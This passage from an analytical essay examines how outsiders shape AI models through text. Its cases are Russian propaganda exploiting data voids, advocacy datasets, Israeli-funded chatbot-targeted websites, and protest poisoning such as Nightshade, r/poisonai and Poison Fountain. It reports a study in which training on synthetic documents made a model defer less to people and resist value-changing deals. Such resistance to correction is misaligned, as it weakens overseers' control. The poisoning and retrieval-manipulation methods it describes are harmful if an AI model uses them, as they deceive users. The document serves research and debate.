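A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little, so that unreliable ones dominate. Researchers first used the term for search engines. Alyukov and colleagues propose that data voids, rather than grooming, lead chatbots to cite Pravda sites, because the chatbots find nothing better. They argue that if the network had groomed the models, its links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. Instead, all 34 answers that linked to Pravda sites were about obscure claims, such as one that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of those answers and xAI's Grok-2 gave the other six.

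The study's data also suggest that the network did not cause most of the false answers. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim but never linked to a Pravda site. Across all the chatbots, only four answers used Pravda links to support a false claim. The rest may have come from other websites, training data or guesswork, which the study wasn't designed to tell apart.

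However, NewsGuard editor Sadeghi (2025) had already argued in *AI and Data Voids* that propagandists can exploit data voids on purpose. In January 2025 Russian state media reported that a missile strike had killed Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 pilot who was training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Before the story appeared, the name was linked only to an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America, so there was little to contradict the story, and several chatbots repeated it as fact.

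Anyone who invents an event creates a data void around it, because honest reporters have no reason to write about something that didn't happen. Grooming and data voids are therefore compatible explanations, since a void explains why a chatbot relies on a bad source and grooming may explain why the source is there. Alyukov and colleagues object that the Pravda network translates whatever it finds, whether or not Western media have covered it, and that a campaign to exploit voids would be more selective. But automatic copying takes little effort, and a network that republishes everything will fill many voids without looking for them.

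GDI's test shows that chatbots can be unpredictable on topics with little reliable coverage. Kremlin-aligned sites claimed that Russia had captured Volnoye, a Ukrainian village, which GDI says was false. When GDI asked Mistral Large about this eight times, it sometimes reported finding no evidence and sometimes stated the claim as fact. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation.

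Blocking known propaganda sites may not help much. GDI tried this with Claude, using a list of 191 sites, and the sites almost disappeared from the search results. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other), though the sample was too small to be conclusive. Sadeghi describes a similar result in NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, where some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but repeated the same stories from other Russian sources. Because the network copies all its stories, blocking it leaves the originals available.

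By late 2026 those other sources seem to have mattered far more than the network. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), from an Estonian blog about propaganda, describes a NATO-accredited centre's study of 18,263 chatbot answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 4% of those in Latvian. But Pravda sites accounted for only 1% of the references to hostile sources. The chatbots relied much more on openly Russian institutions such as the foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik. The source they cited most was BB.lv, the Latvian site that reported NewsGuard's count of the network. The researchers judged that BB.lv follows Kremlin narratives.

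### From the archive to the model

The chatbots in these tests could search the web, so their false answers may not have come from training. In NewsGuard's report of March 2025, one chatbot cited a Pravda article from 20 February. A company could hardly have trained a model on that article, tested it and released it in two weeks, so the chatbot almost certainly found it through a search. The report also describes the network as saturating training data, but its audit couldn't test that claim.

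DFRLab found that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the main English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. An earlier DFRLab report, *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, had counted 257,800 articles on the site, so the archive still held only a small part of it. A single monthly release of Common Crawl contains about two billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one release, they would make up 0.002% of it. Their share would be much higher in material on subjects the network favours, as Waight and colleagues found for Chinese state media in material on Chinese politics.

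Most archived web pages are filtered out before a model is trained. The Olmo 3 developers kept about one in eighty of the web documents they started with, and at that rate 40,000 pages would become 500. An even smaller share of Pravda pages might remain, since the network posts the same text many times and developers remove duplicates. DFRLab cites the experiment in which 250 documents planted a backdoor, but that experiment didn't test whether documents can change a model's beliefs.

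To look for propaganda inside a trained model, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it produced the rest. This model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so it couldn't provide a proper test of Pravda text. DFRLab tried other material instead:

| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
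|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Mostly too recent to test |
| RT article on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Not reproduced |
| News pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms that distributes state media | Pages archived without their text | Not reproduced |
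| Chinese state broadcaster's press release that Glassbridge sites also carried | Archived with its text | Reproduced almost word for word |

The RT result is strong evidence that Meta trained the model on that article or a copy of it. It is not evidence about covert mass publishing, because RT is an openly state-run outlet with a large audience. It also doesn't show that a chatbot would present the article's claims as true, because a model that has learned a text well enough to continue it may still answer that it is false when someone asks.

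The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret because models can recite only a little of their training data. DFRLab takes the result as evidence that text in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily reach a model, and Meta may well have filtered the site out. But Llama could also have trained on thousands of Doppelgänger pages and still failed this test.

Glassbridge failed because its news pages load their text with JavaScript, code that runs in a reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript, so the archive contains empty pages. The crawler could read the press releases on the same sites because they were ordinary text.

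The archive figures show that the Pravda network's text is now available to developers who train on Common Crawl, but not that anyone has trained a model on it. DFRLab goes too far in predicting that it will "almost certainly" skew future models. The network might also reach models through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports links to the network's sites in Wikipedia articles, and a filter that removes Pravda pages would not remove a Wikipedia sentence based on one.

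In 2026, the Institute of the Estonian Language released a benchmark that comes closer to measuring what models have learned. Models answer questions about Russian propaganda narratives without access to web search. Claude Fable 5 came first with 95.2, while Mistral's models were in the bottom third, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* The best model from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 73.1, which would put it in the bottom third of models released in 2026, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026).

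Models became better at rejecting Russian propaganda while the network's pages were accumulating in Common Crawl. The pages may have had an effect that better post-training outweighed, much as post-training removed most of the planted preference for Boeing. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers and may have favoured models from its own family, although experts from Propastop checked its grading. Still, if mass publishing had seriously distorted the leading models, this benchmark should have shown some sign of it.

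Training data can also counter the network. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and others found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers about false claims once the articles enter its training data.

The Pravda network's operators probably intended to influence AI models, whereas the influence in the Chinese case was apparently unintended. The network's influence through training is unproven, however. The NIST definition of data poisoning requires an adversary to control part of the training data and does not mention success. On that definition, the operators would be poisoning a model as soon as a developer trained it on their pages, even if its answers stayed the same. If filters removed every page, they would only have attempted it. The definition doesn't apply when a chatbot finds one of their articles through a search and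 repeats it, although the user gets the same false answer from the same people.

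## Advocates who write text for AI training

Some outsiders write for language models more openly than the Pravda network, whose operators don't explain themselves to developers or readers. An animal welfare group has released its training documents with a paper on how well they work, and the founder of a small publishing project used a grant to generate thousands of novels about friendly AI. American firms working for the Israeli government run websites that chatbots sometimes quote, and they file their contracts and articles with the US Justice Department. Developers might well want the animal welfare documents, have little use for the novels, and have good reason to keep any government's advocacy out of their models.

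### Documents about animal welfare

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a small donation-funded research group, wants language models to take animals' interests into account. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Jasmine Brazilek and Miles Tidmarsh describe about 2,700 synthetic documents they made for this purpose. The memos, news articles and research abstracts describe organisations that consider animal welfare and get better results, such as greater efficiency or more innovation, without telling the reader to care about animals. One document is a grant proposal to test whether pheromone diffusers calm cats in hospital. The researchers hope a model will come to associate compassion with competence.

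Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote the documents from a template filled in with a subject, document type and line of reasoning picked at random from lists. The template included a supposed Berkeley finding that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest develop empathy for non-human beings. It also called for realistic statistics and confirmation from a randomly chosen institution. The documents therefore credit institutions with research they never did. The researchers found such appeals to authority especially effective.

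To test the documents, the researchers used them to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They trained another copy by instruction tuning, using questions paired with answers that showed concern for animals. Then they wrote 26 questions, such as how a city could relocate a colony of foxes from a park, and asked both copies to answer them. A Gemini model graded each answer on up to 13 criteria. The copy trained on the documents scored 77%, and the other scored 40%. The table shows what happened when the researchers trained both copies further on ordinary questions and answers unrelated to animals.

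| Unrelated examples added afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' lead had disappeared after 5,000 examples, far fewer than a commercial developer would use. The comparison was also uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as many tokens about compassion as the answers (5.12 million versus 0.19 million).

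A second comparison is more informative. The researchers trained one copy of the model on animal documents and another on documents about urban density, generated in the same way. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the first scored 55.7% and the second 44.8%. The animal documents therefore still had an effect, even though they no longer did better than questions and answers. But a model can evidently score 45% without special training on animals, so the benchmark must partly measure how well a model answers questions in general. That would also explain why unrelated training raised the score of the copy trained on questions and answers.

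Another weakness is that the researchers have not checked whether Gemini's grades agree with those of human experts, and Gemini may give higher grades to answers that resemble its own writing. Scores were 47% when Gemini wrote the documents, 38% when Anthropic's Claude wrote them and 37% when xAI's Grok did. The researchers suggest that Gemini's broader training made it better at the task, but a Gemini model also did the grading. All the experiments used a single small model, and some comparisons rest on one training run each.

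The animal documents also had side effects. On a separate set of questions, they made the model more compassionate towards humans, whom the documents never mention. They also seem to have made it defer less to people and resist deals that would change its values. The researchers read this as a loss of corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, though the model's score on a standard test of corrigibility did not change. They think the loss could be good or bad, depending on the model's initial values. A developer that wants to keep control of its models might be more concerned.

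The values are contested too. Most people oppose cruelty to animals, but the benchmark tests for more than that. A model loses marks if it suggests that some animals deserve less care because of their species or how people use them, yet many people think a pet dog deserves more care than a farmed fish. A model also gains marks for raising large-scale harm to animals when the user hasn't asked about it. The researchers describe animal welfare as a left-wing topic, which is partly why they chose urban density for the control. If a company trained a model on the documents, its customers would get a model that takes one side of a moral dispute, and most of them would not have chosen it.

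The group has published its documents, models and benchmark for anyone to use. It hopes to persuade AI companies to write better documents, and doesn't expect them to train on these. Because the same method can instil bad values, the paper also calls for developers to disclose when they use it and to involve a range of people in choosing the values.

### Five thousand novels about friendly AI

Silverbook proposed a cheaper and less careful experiment in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*. He wanted the stories to make future AI systems kinder, although the proposal's web address contains the word "poison". Like Tice and colleagues, he worried that models learn how an AI behaves from stories in which it betrays people. ACX Grants, a programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave him $5,000 in 2025.

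Silverbook guessed that a training set contains about a trillion words, including perhaps a billion words of fiction about AI. If the AI misbehaves in 70% of that fiction, there are 300 million words about good AI. His software could produce a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so 3,000 books would double the friendly fiction for about $7,000. Counting in millions of words, its share of all fiction about AI would change as follows:

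Before: 300 / (300 + 700) = 30%

After: 600 / (600 + 700) ≈ 46%

Waight and colleagues call this tactic flooding when a government uses it. The calculation assumes that every book would reach the training data, but developers discard most web pages. Even if every book got through, 300 million words would be only 0.03% of a trillion, compared with about 1% for the synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues used. Silverbook himself wrote that any alignment strategy that depends on the internet being nice is "already doomed", but that he wanted to try it anyway.

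Aaron Silverbook produced 5,000 novels and released them as a single dataset in a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, rather than flooding the internet with them. He invited others to experiment with the dataset. The novels retell existing plots with a helpful AI added, because the models he used were bad at ending stories they had plotted themselves. Readers had sent in about 200 plot suggestions, but most were too sketchy for a model to follow.

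Tice and colleagues found that novels of this kind had much less effect than documents written to match the test. Silverbook's team then generated 40,000 short stories about angelic beings who are always good to people. The idea was to train a model on the stories and then tell it that it was one of these beings, which might avoid the influence of training data about treacherous AI. *Special Persona Training*, the team's report on the stories, describes the results as mildly positive. Plain, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better than the stories.

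Silverbook's team has become more pessimistic about fiction as a result. It suspects that the stories are far too repetitive for people to enjoy, yet still not nearly repetitive enough to train a model well. If that is right, the best text for changing a model is text that hardly anyone would want to read. Such text does no harm to human readers if it stays in a dataset, but it would be a nuisance across the public web. The team also worries that developers would confuse a model by misleading it about what it is.

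### What Israel paid for

The Israeli government's effort is much larger, and it is unusually well documented because of a US law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). FARA requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and file their contracts and copies of the material they distribute. Anyone can read the filings online.

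In August 2025 Israel signed a contract with Clock Tower X, a company run by Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. The money passed through the German branch of Havas, a French advertising group. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) valued the contract at $6 million through the end of that year. Most of the work had little to do with AI. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that argues for a more restrained US foreign policy, reported that at least 80% of the content had to suit young audiences on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. But the contract also required "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT is the name of OpenAI's models, though people sometimes use it for chatbots in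 general.

Clock Tower X set up at least 11 websites that each look like the work of a separate organisation with its own interests. Justorium covers law, Allyvia covers the alliance between Israel and the United States, and Fact Signal is presented as a fact-checker. All the sites carry a statement that the company runs them on behalf of the State of Israel.

Piro, a New York media company, began similar work in 2026. The table shows the main agreements whose terms appear in the filings or press reports.

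| Company | Date | Amount | Work described | Mention of chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock Tower X | August to December 2025 | $6 million | Content for young Americans, websites, search engine optimisation | Yes |
| Clock Tower X | April to October 2026 | $31.5 million | "Digital Advertising" | No |
| Piro | April 2026 | $900,000 | "Digital Storytelling Pilot", with video production the largest cost | No |
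| Piro | July 2026 | $100,000 | "Fact-Based Content Initiative" | None reported |

In its filing for the second agreement, Clock Tower X (2026) described the purpose as a nationwide campaign against antisemitism and listed seven monthly payments of $4.5 million. Piro's terms come from its registration on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026) and from The Jerusalem Post, which reviewed the later filings.

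Some news reports describe a $46.5 million contract to influence chatbots. That figure seems to be the total for Clock Tower X, combining the two agreements in the table with a $9 million agreement between them that the Washington Examiner reported (6 + 9 + 31.5 = 46.5). The companies labelled at least two thirds of this money as advertising, and the filings don't give a separate price for the websites, so the chatbot work could be a small part of the total cost.

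Piro's work led to the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website in the style of a think tank. It published 124 reports in nine days in August 2026, according to *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026). Many of the titles are questions people might ask a chatbot, such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?" Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) ran 12 of the reports through an AI detector, which rated 11 as machine-written with high confidence. Such detectors make mistakes, but people would struggle to write reports that quickly.

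The reports have footnotes and a neutral tone. According to one, there is only weak evidence that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents, which contradicts a claim by Israel's prime minister. Others are more helpful to the client. The Hanover Institute's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) examined the wording of popular videos about the war and concluded that 19 of them contain contested claims, most of which fit the Palestinian account.

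In September Thakker (2026), in *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda*, reported yet another Israeli-funded site that seemed designed for chatbots.

### Who was told

Covert publishers such as the Pravda network disclose far less than these companies do. The Hanover Institute says on its website that it is government-funded and therefore doesn't call itself independent, nonpartisan or neutral. It doesn't name its researchers, saying the subject attracts harassment. It also says it files every report with the Justice Department, whose register listed dozens of submissions from Piro within a month. When the Washington Examiner asked Parscale about the Clock Tower X sites, he said the newspaper had uncovered nothing because his filings were public.

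The aim is stated less openly in the filings. Piro told the Justice Department that its work might include communications to influence the US public, but the agreement it submitted doesn't mention AI. Piro advertises content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility" on its website. Its co-founder Daniel Rosenberg told Politico that the work for Israel was meant to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record and counter misinformation.

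Disclosure to the Justice Department also does little to inform someone who asks a chatbot a question. They see the answer and perhaps a link to a site with a name like Allyvia, but the statement about Israel is at the bottom of a page they may never open. Responsible Statecraft reports that chatbots often cite Parscale's sites without mentioning who pays for them. Developers get no special notice either, and nothing in the filings or press coverage suggests that anyone asked OpenAI, Google or Anthropic whether they wanted this material.

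### Training or retrieval?

The clause about "GPT conversations" could refer to training or retrieval. Ynet's *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels* took it to mean material that could shape training data, but the rest of the contract points towards retrieval. It required monthly search engine optimisation campaigns, and Israel would judge the company partly on how far its content changed people's attitudes. The first agreement also lasted about four months, which is very little time for text to enter a model through training.

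The timing is even clearer for the Hanover Institute, which began publishing on 6 August 2026. Within weeks, Politico found ChatGPT citing it in answers to neutral questions. The Jerusalem Post found that Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, relied heavily on the institute when asked whether the Israeli army is the most moral in the world. Both chatbots must have found the institute's reports through search.

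Drop Site, an investigative news outlet, reported that Perplexity answered "Yes" when asked whether closer military cooperation with Israel benefits the United States, and listed Allyvia as its top source. Summarizing the investigation, Responsible Statecraft wrote that chatbots had been "successfully trained" on Parscale's sites. But a citation only shows that a chatbot found a page, and nobody has published evidence that any developer trained a model on these sites.

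Even the effect on retrieval is uneven. The Washington Examiner couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the Clock Tower X sites. The Jerusalem Post got no citations of the Hanover Institute from Claude or Gemini, and Grok answered without using any sources. Both newspapers' tests consisted of a few questions on particular days. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude's search results vary over time and that the company works to reduce low-quality sources.

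Retrieval was therefore probably the main target, but crawlers could still collect the text for later training data, as they can any other page. Its source might then be harder to trace, because a model can repeat a claim it learned in training without a link, and the software that extracts text from web pages may discard the footer that names the State of Israel.

### Offering text and scattering it

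Brazilek and Tidmarsh offered their text to developers, and Silverbook eventually did the same. Each collection is in one place, with a description of its contents and purpose. A developer can read it, try it on a small model, use part of it or ignore it. If the text later turns out to do harm, for example because the drop in corrigibility causes problems, the developer knows what to remove.

Someone who scatters the same text across the web takes most of these choices away from the developer, who has to find the text among billions of pages before deciding what to do with it. If the text gets through, any change it causes in the model is hard to trace back to it. A developer could block the few known names that Israel's contractors published under, but would have no such list for an advocate who used thousands of comment sections.

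Scattering can also turn a harmless document into a hoax. The animal welfare documents contain invented findings from supposedly trustworthy institutions. Researchers who download the dataset know this, but if someone posted the same documents as ordinary web pages, readers could mistake them for real research. A chatbot could also cite one to a farmer asking whether better hen housing will pay for itself.

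The difference isn't always this clear. Anyone can copy a public dataset into a larger one and leave out its description, and another developer may then train on the text without having knowingly accepted it. Silverbook's team has also put its later stories on a website for people to read, where a crawler could find them.

Advocates have reason to prefer scattering because a developer can turn down an offer. Brazilek and Tidmarsh already expect companies not to use their documents. An advocate who cares more about the outcome than about permission could post them instead, and cost would hardly be an obstacle at a few dollars for a whole book. The chance that any one page reaches a model is small, but it may be higher than the chance that a large company agrees to use the documents.

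### Counterfeit opinion

Advocates can defend scattering by arguing that everything people publish online may influence models anyway. *Hyperstition studies*, an entry in the Shallow Review survey of AI safety research, describes the loop that Silverbook wanted to change, in which stories about AI become training data and so shape how AI behaves. Novelists who write about murderous robots never asked developers for permission. People who stay silent leave more of the data to others, which doesn't make it neutral. Parscale made a related argument, telling the Washington Examiner that getting accurate information into AI systems is ethical and important because they now shape what the public understands.

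This is a good answer to people who object to influence as such, but a weaker one to those who object that mass-produced text misrepresents public opinion. A model learns partly from how often an idea appears in its training data. When people write for themselves, a common idea is usually one that many of them hold or care about. Silverbook's plan would have raised the share of friendly fiction from 30% to 46% even if no novelist had become more hopeful about AI. In the training data, that increase would look the same as a real change in what people think.

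The web has never represented people's views evenly. American sites are heavily overrepresented, and rich organisations have always been able to publish more than poor ones. Developers also change how often material appears in the training data, as the Olmo team did when it removed exact copies. Removing copies is effective against someone who pastes the same article onto a thousand pages, but language models have made it easy to express one view in a thousand different ways. A filter for exact duplicates would keep all 124 Hanover reports, because they are separate texts.

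How much this matters depends on what the text is presented as. Silverbook's novels are openly machine-made fiction, and a novel isn't evidence in the way a study is. The Hanover Institute gains authority by presenting its work as independent research. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, called it "a perfect mimicry of a typical credible American think tank" in an interview with Responsible Statecraft. The 11 Clock Tower X sites give the impression that many organisations have reached the same conclusions separately. This is objectionable even if every fact on the sites is correct, because they misrepresent how many people are speaking.

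Israel could have published the same arguments under its own name on one government website, which would have been ordinary advocacy. Chatbots might well have cited that website too, as they cited openly Russian institutions in the study of Latvia's election.

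## Poisoning as protest

Advocates with benign aims want a model to learn something from their text, while other people want models to learn wrongly. These people often willingly call this poisoning and defend it as a protest against companies that took their work without asking, or against AI in general.

### Pictures that mislead a model

The best-known tool for such protests is Nightshade, made for artists and released in January 2024. An image model learns from pictures paired with captions. Nightshade alters a picture so slightly that a person hardly notices, but a model learns from it as if it showed something else. In a University of Chicago podcast, Ben Zhao, one of the tool's makers, gave the example of a picture of a cow in a pasture that a model processes as an old car. After training on enough of these pictures, the model draws a car when someone asks for a cow.

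Corrupting what a model learns about one thing takes surprisingly few pictures, because only a tiny part of a dataset concerns any one thing. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found that in a dataset of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of the nouns they looked up each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images, or fewer than 240,000. Ordinary pictures of cows also differ in pose, background and caption, so their effects on the model partly cancel out, whereas a poisoner can make every picture have the same effect. The researchers needed 500 to 1,000 cat pictures with captions about dogs to corrupt a model's concept of a dog. With Nightshade, fewer than 100 pictures were enough in the newest version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model.

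The damage spread to related subjects. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures of dragons and pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy illustrator. After about 250 separate attacks on different subjects, the model could no longer generate meaningful images. Shan and colleagues say that Nightshade is meant to change a model for all its users. Glaze, an earlier tool from the same laboratory, is meant only to stop people from training their own copy of a model to imitate one artist.

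The researchers got these results by poisoning models themselves, and there is no good public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial model. According to MediaNama (2024), Nightshade's developers warned that AI companies would eventually find ways around it.

### How a search engine announced Trump's death

The protest of 2026 mostly uses text, and much of it is humorous. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group founded in January, post absurd claims and treat them as true, hoping AI systems will repeat them. One post claimed that vanilla soy lattes are legally three bean soup. The group had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

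In June, members claimed that President Trump had died of rabies after Vice President Vance bit him. They said Vance was 205 years old and that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had recommended the bite based on an article he wrote in red crayon at 14. A website called WKNA49 then published the story as news. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes WKNA49 as a fake news site that seems to run largely on AI. The site called the crayon article "literature Kennedy produced during his youth", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. The Tom's Guide reporter mistook WKNA49 for an official news channel.

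The search engine DuckDuckGo then returned the false answer that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. The answer cited WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). The joke was obvious on Reddit, but most of the clues were gone by the time the story reached someone searching for news of the president.

This could happen without any model learning the story in training. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, the feature, Search Assist, scans the web and writes an answer from what it finds. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) lists models from other developers that the company uses. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, came out in 2025, before the Reddit group existed.

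Despite its title, Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes another case of retrieval. A journalist invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website and ranked himself first, and leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. Reddit makes such tricks easier. A researcher told 404 Media that a snippet of 11 to 15 words can sway an AI search tool if it closely resembles the user's question.

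### Bad text for crawlers

Poison Fountain, which also began in January 2026, targets AI training itself. Futurism reports that it offers website owners links to a nearly endless supply of faulty computer code, which they can place where crawlers will collect it. The organisers are anonymous, but one told The Register that members work for major American AI companies. They write on the project's website that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". They don't think regulation can stop a technology that is already everywhere.

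Other people want to punish only the crawlers that ignore a site's rules. Many sites have a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that crawlers should stay out of, but crawlers can ignore it. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* describes traps that feed worthless text to those that do. Critics told the maker of one trap that it wastes electricity. He answered that AI companies would use enormous amounts anyway, and that the cost might push them to ask permission or pay.

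Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, has a commercial tool that leads unauthorised crawlers into a maze of realistic but irrelevant pages, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* (2025). Its main purpose is to waste the crawlers' time without revealing that they have been detected.

### Little sign of damage to trained models

Nobody has shown that r/poisonai or Poison Fountain has changed a trained model. A few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, but a vast number of other pages contradict r/poisonai's claim that Trump is dead. A developer could also exclude all of r/poisonai with a single rule. If many sites carried Poison Fountain's code, it would be harder to recognise by its address, but developers can run code to see whether it works. According to Futurism, it is unclear how many sites will join and how easily companies will filter the material out.

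Developers may not mind this kind of protest very much. Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that developers will accept some poisoned data from Reddit because they also get grammar, vocabulary and jargon from it. A model can still learn how people write English from a false post about rabies.

DuckDuckGo said Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", corrected the answer and promised updates. Reddit told AdNews that it uses language models to detect coordinated fake behaviour but has taken no action against r/poisonai, because the group is clearly satire. The makers of image models have said little publicly about Nightshade. Zhao says some people at AI companies are unhappy with him, but many employees of large technology companies privately support the work.

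In *AI poisoning*, the Polish writer Wilkowski (2026) accepts that AI systems are easy to manipulate but doubts that manipulating them amounts to resistance against the exploitation of creative work. The rabies story supports his doubt, because it embarrassed a search company that uses other firms' models but didn't help any artists.

### What a developer can forfeit

The best argument for poisoning starts from consent. Zhao calls opt-out lists a "mirage of consent", because a company can ignore its own list and the artist can't prove it. The claim that artists can't prove it is slightly too strong, since models do reproduce some of their training data. He describes the artist Kelly McKernan, who found that a large training set included her work and that the image service Midjourney was suggesting her name to users as a style to copy. Her income collapsed within a year. Small publishers also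 have little bargaining power, since a company can offer them a nominal fee and take the text anyway if they refuse.

Nightshade is supposed to change that by making unlicensed pictures expensive to clean up. Zhao's colleague Heather Zheng says in the same podcast, "If you use the data ethically, your model is fine." Thomson, a researcher in visual communication, also defends data poisoning as a response to intrusion on artists' and users' moral rights. Agnew, McKee and colleagues (2023), mostly at Google DeepMind, argue more generally for "technologies of resistance" that give control back to people whose data others collect.

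Writing in Techdirt in June 2026, Tori Noble argues that automated reading of public pages is central to an open internet. Journalists use it for investigations, and the Internet Archive uses it to preserve old websites. She concedes that AI crawlers can slow sites down or knock them offline. If she is right, a developer that copies a public picture may have done nothing wrong. But her argument doesn't give the developer a right to an unaltered picture, because an artist may put almost anything on her own website, and a crawler collects it as it is.

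The claim that artists have no other leverage was also stronger in 2023 than it is now. Zhao himself mentions lawsuits, licensing deals and a Tennessee law that protects musicians' voices, and he and Zheng hope the law will make their tools unnecessary. Still, a lawsuit takes years, and most illustrators can't afford one.

Suppose an artist posts a clear notice against AI training and a developer ignores it. I think the artist's poisoned picture is legitimate as far as the developer is concerned, because the developer could have avoided all harm by respecting the notice. If the picture were only excusable, poisoning it would still be wrong, but we would blame the artist less because of the circumstances.

 

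The consent argument applies to less of what r/poisonai does. Google and OpenAI signed agreements with Reddit in 2024 to use its content, so a developer that pays gets the false stories along with everything else. Reddit's users may resent a deal they had no part in, but their posts also affect companies that follow the rules. Poison Fountain's case doesn't depend on consent, because its organisers want to damage AI systems however their developers obtained the data.

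### Salt in the sugar bowl

A developer can forfeit its own right to complain about poisoning, but its users, who receive the false answers, have done nothing to forfeit theirs.

In an essay republished by Stuff (2026), Claire Tanner and two colleagues at Monash University argue that data poisoning can be a form of civil disobedience. They compare it with Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat and the boycott that followed, and with hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. The hotel example is awkward for their case because the salt affects guests, who are not part of the dispute. They acknowledge this problem, saying that people trust AI systems too much and that poisoning could therefore add to the harms it is supposed to resist.

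The comparison with Parks has another weakness. The philosopher John Rawls, whom the essay quotes, thought of civil disobedience as a public act by people willing to accept the legal consequences. Parks broke the rule in front of everyone. Poison in training data usually works only as long as the developer doesn't find it. The members of r/poisonai are unusually open about what they are doing, which is to their credit, but it also makes their posts easy to filter out. (It isn't clear that they are breaking any law. Tanner and colleagues think that computer misuse laws in Britain and the United States might apply to some poisoning.)

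Defenders could reply that users have no right to a good product made from other people's work. This is persuasive when poisoning only makes the product worse. Someone who asks for a picture of a cow and gets a car has lost a convenience, and can see at once that something is wrong. But people have a claim not to be deceived, however the company obtained its data. Someone who gets a plausible false answer about a medicine may act on it, and faulty code can harm people who have never used a chatbot.

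It also matters whether the plan depends on harming users. Nightshade would work best if fear of it led companies to license pictures and no user ever saw a spoiled image. Poison Fountain can succeed only if models work badly for their users. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "collateral damage", but a campaign to make chatbots useless works by harming the people who use them. Even someone who shares the organisers' fear of AI might hesitate, since people may keep relying on a model after it becomes less reliable.

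The rabies story falls in between. It exposed a weakness in AI search, and anyone could check within seconds whether the president was alive. A demonstration like this can be defensible if it is absurd, harmless and quickly explained. The same defence wouldn't cover a believable story about a private person or a drug. DuckDuckGo's carelessness in repeating a false story wouldn't excuse the people who planted it.

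### Withholding, altering and planting

The word "poisoning" covers acts that have little in common morally. A site owner who blocks crawlers or puts articles behind a paywall only withholds them. This can still affect users, since a model may then learn more of its news from state media. But it deceives nobody, and writers don't owe developers their work.

Altering one's own work goes further. The Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* describes a tool that subtly changes images to make it harder for criminals to turn them into deepfakes or abuse material. The police call this data poisoning, but hardly anyone would object to a person protecting a family photograph this way. Glaze is similar because it mainly hinders people who want to copy a particular artist. Nightshade is harder to defend as pure protection because it can teach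 a model something false about a whole subject, such as cows, even when other artists were glad to license their pictures of it.

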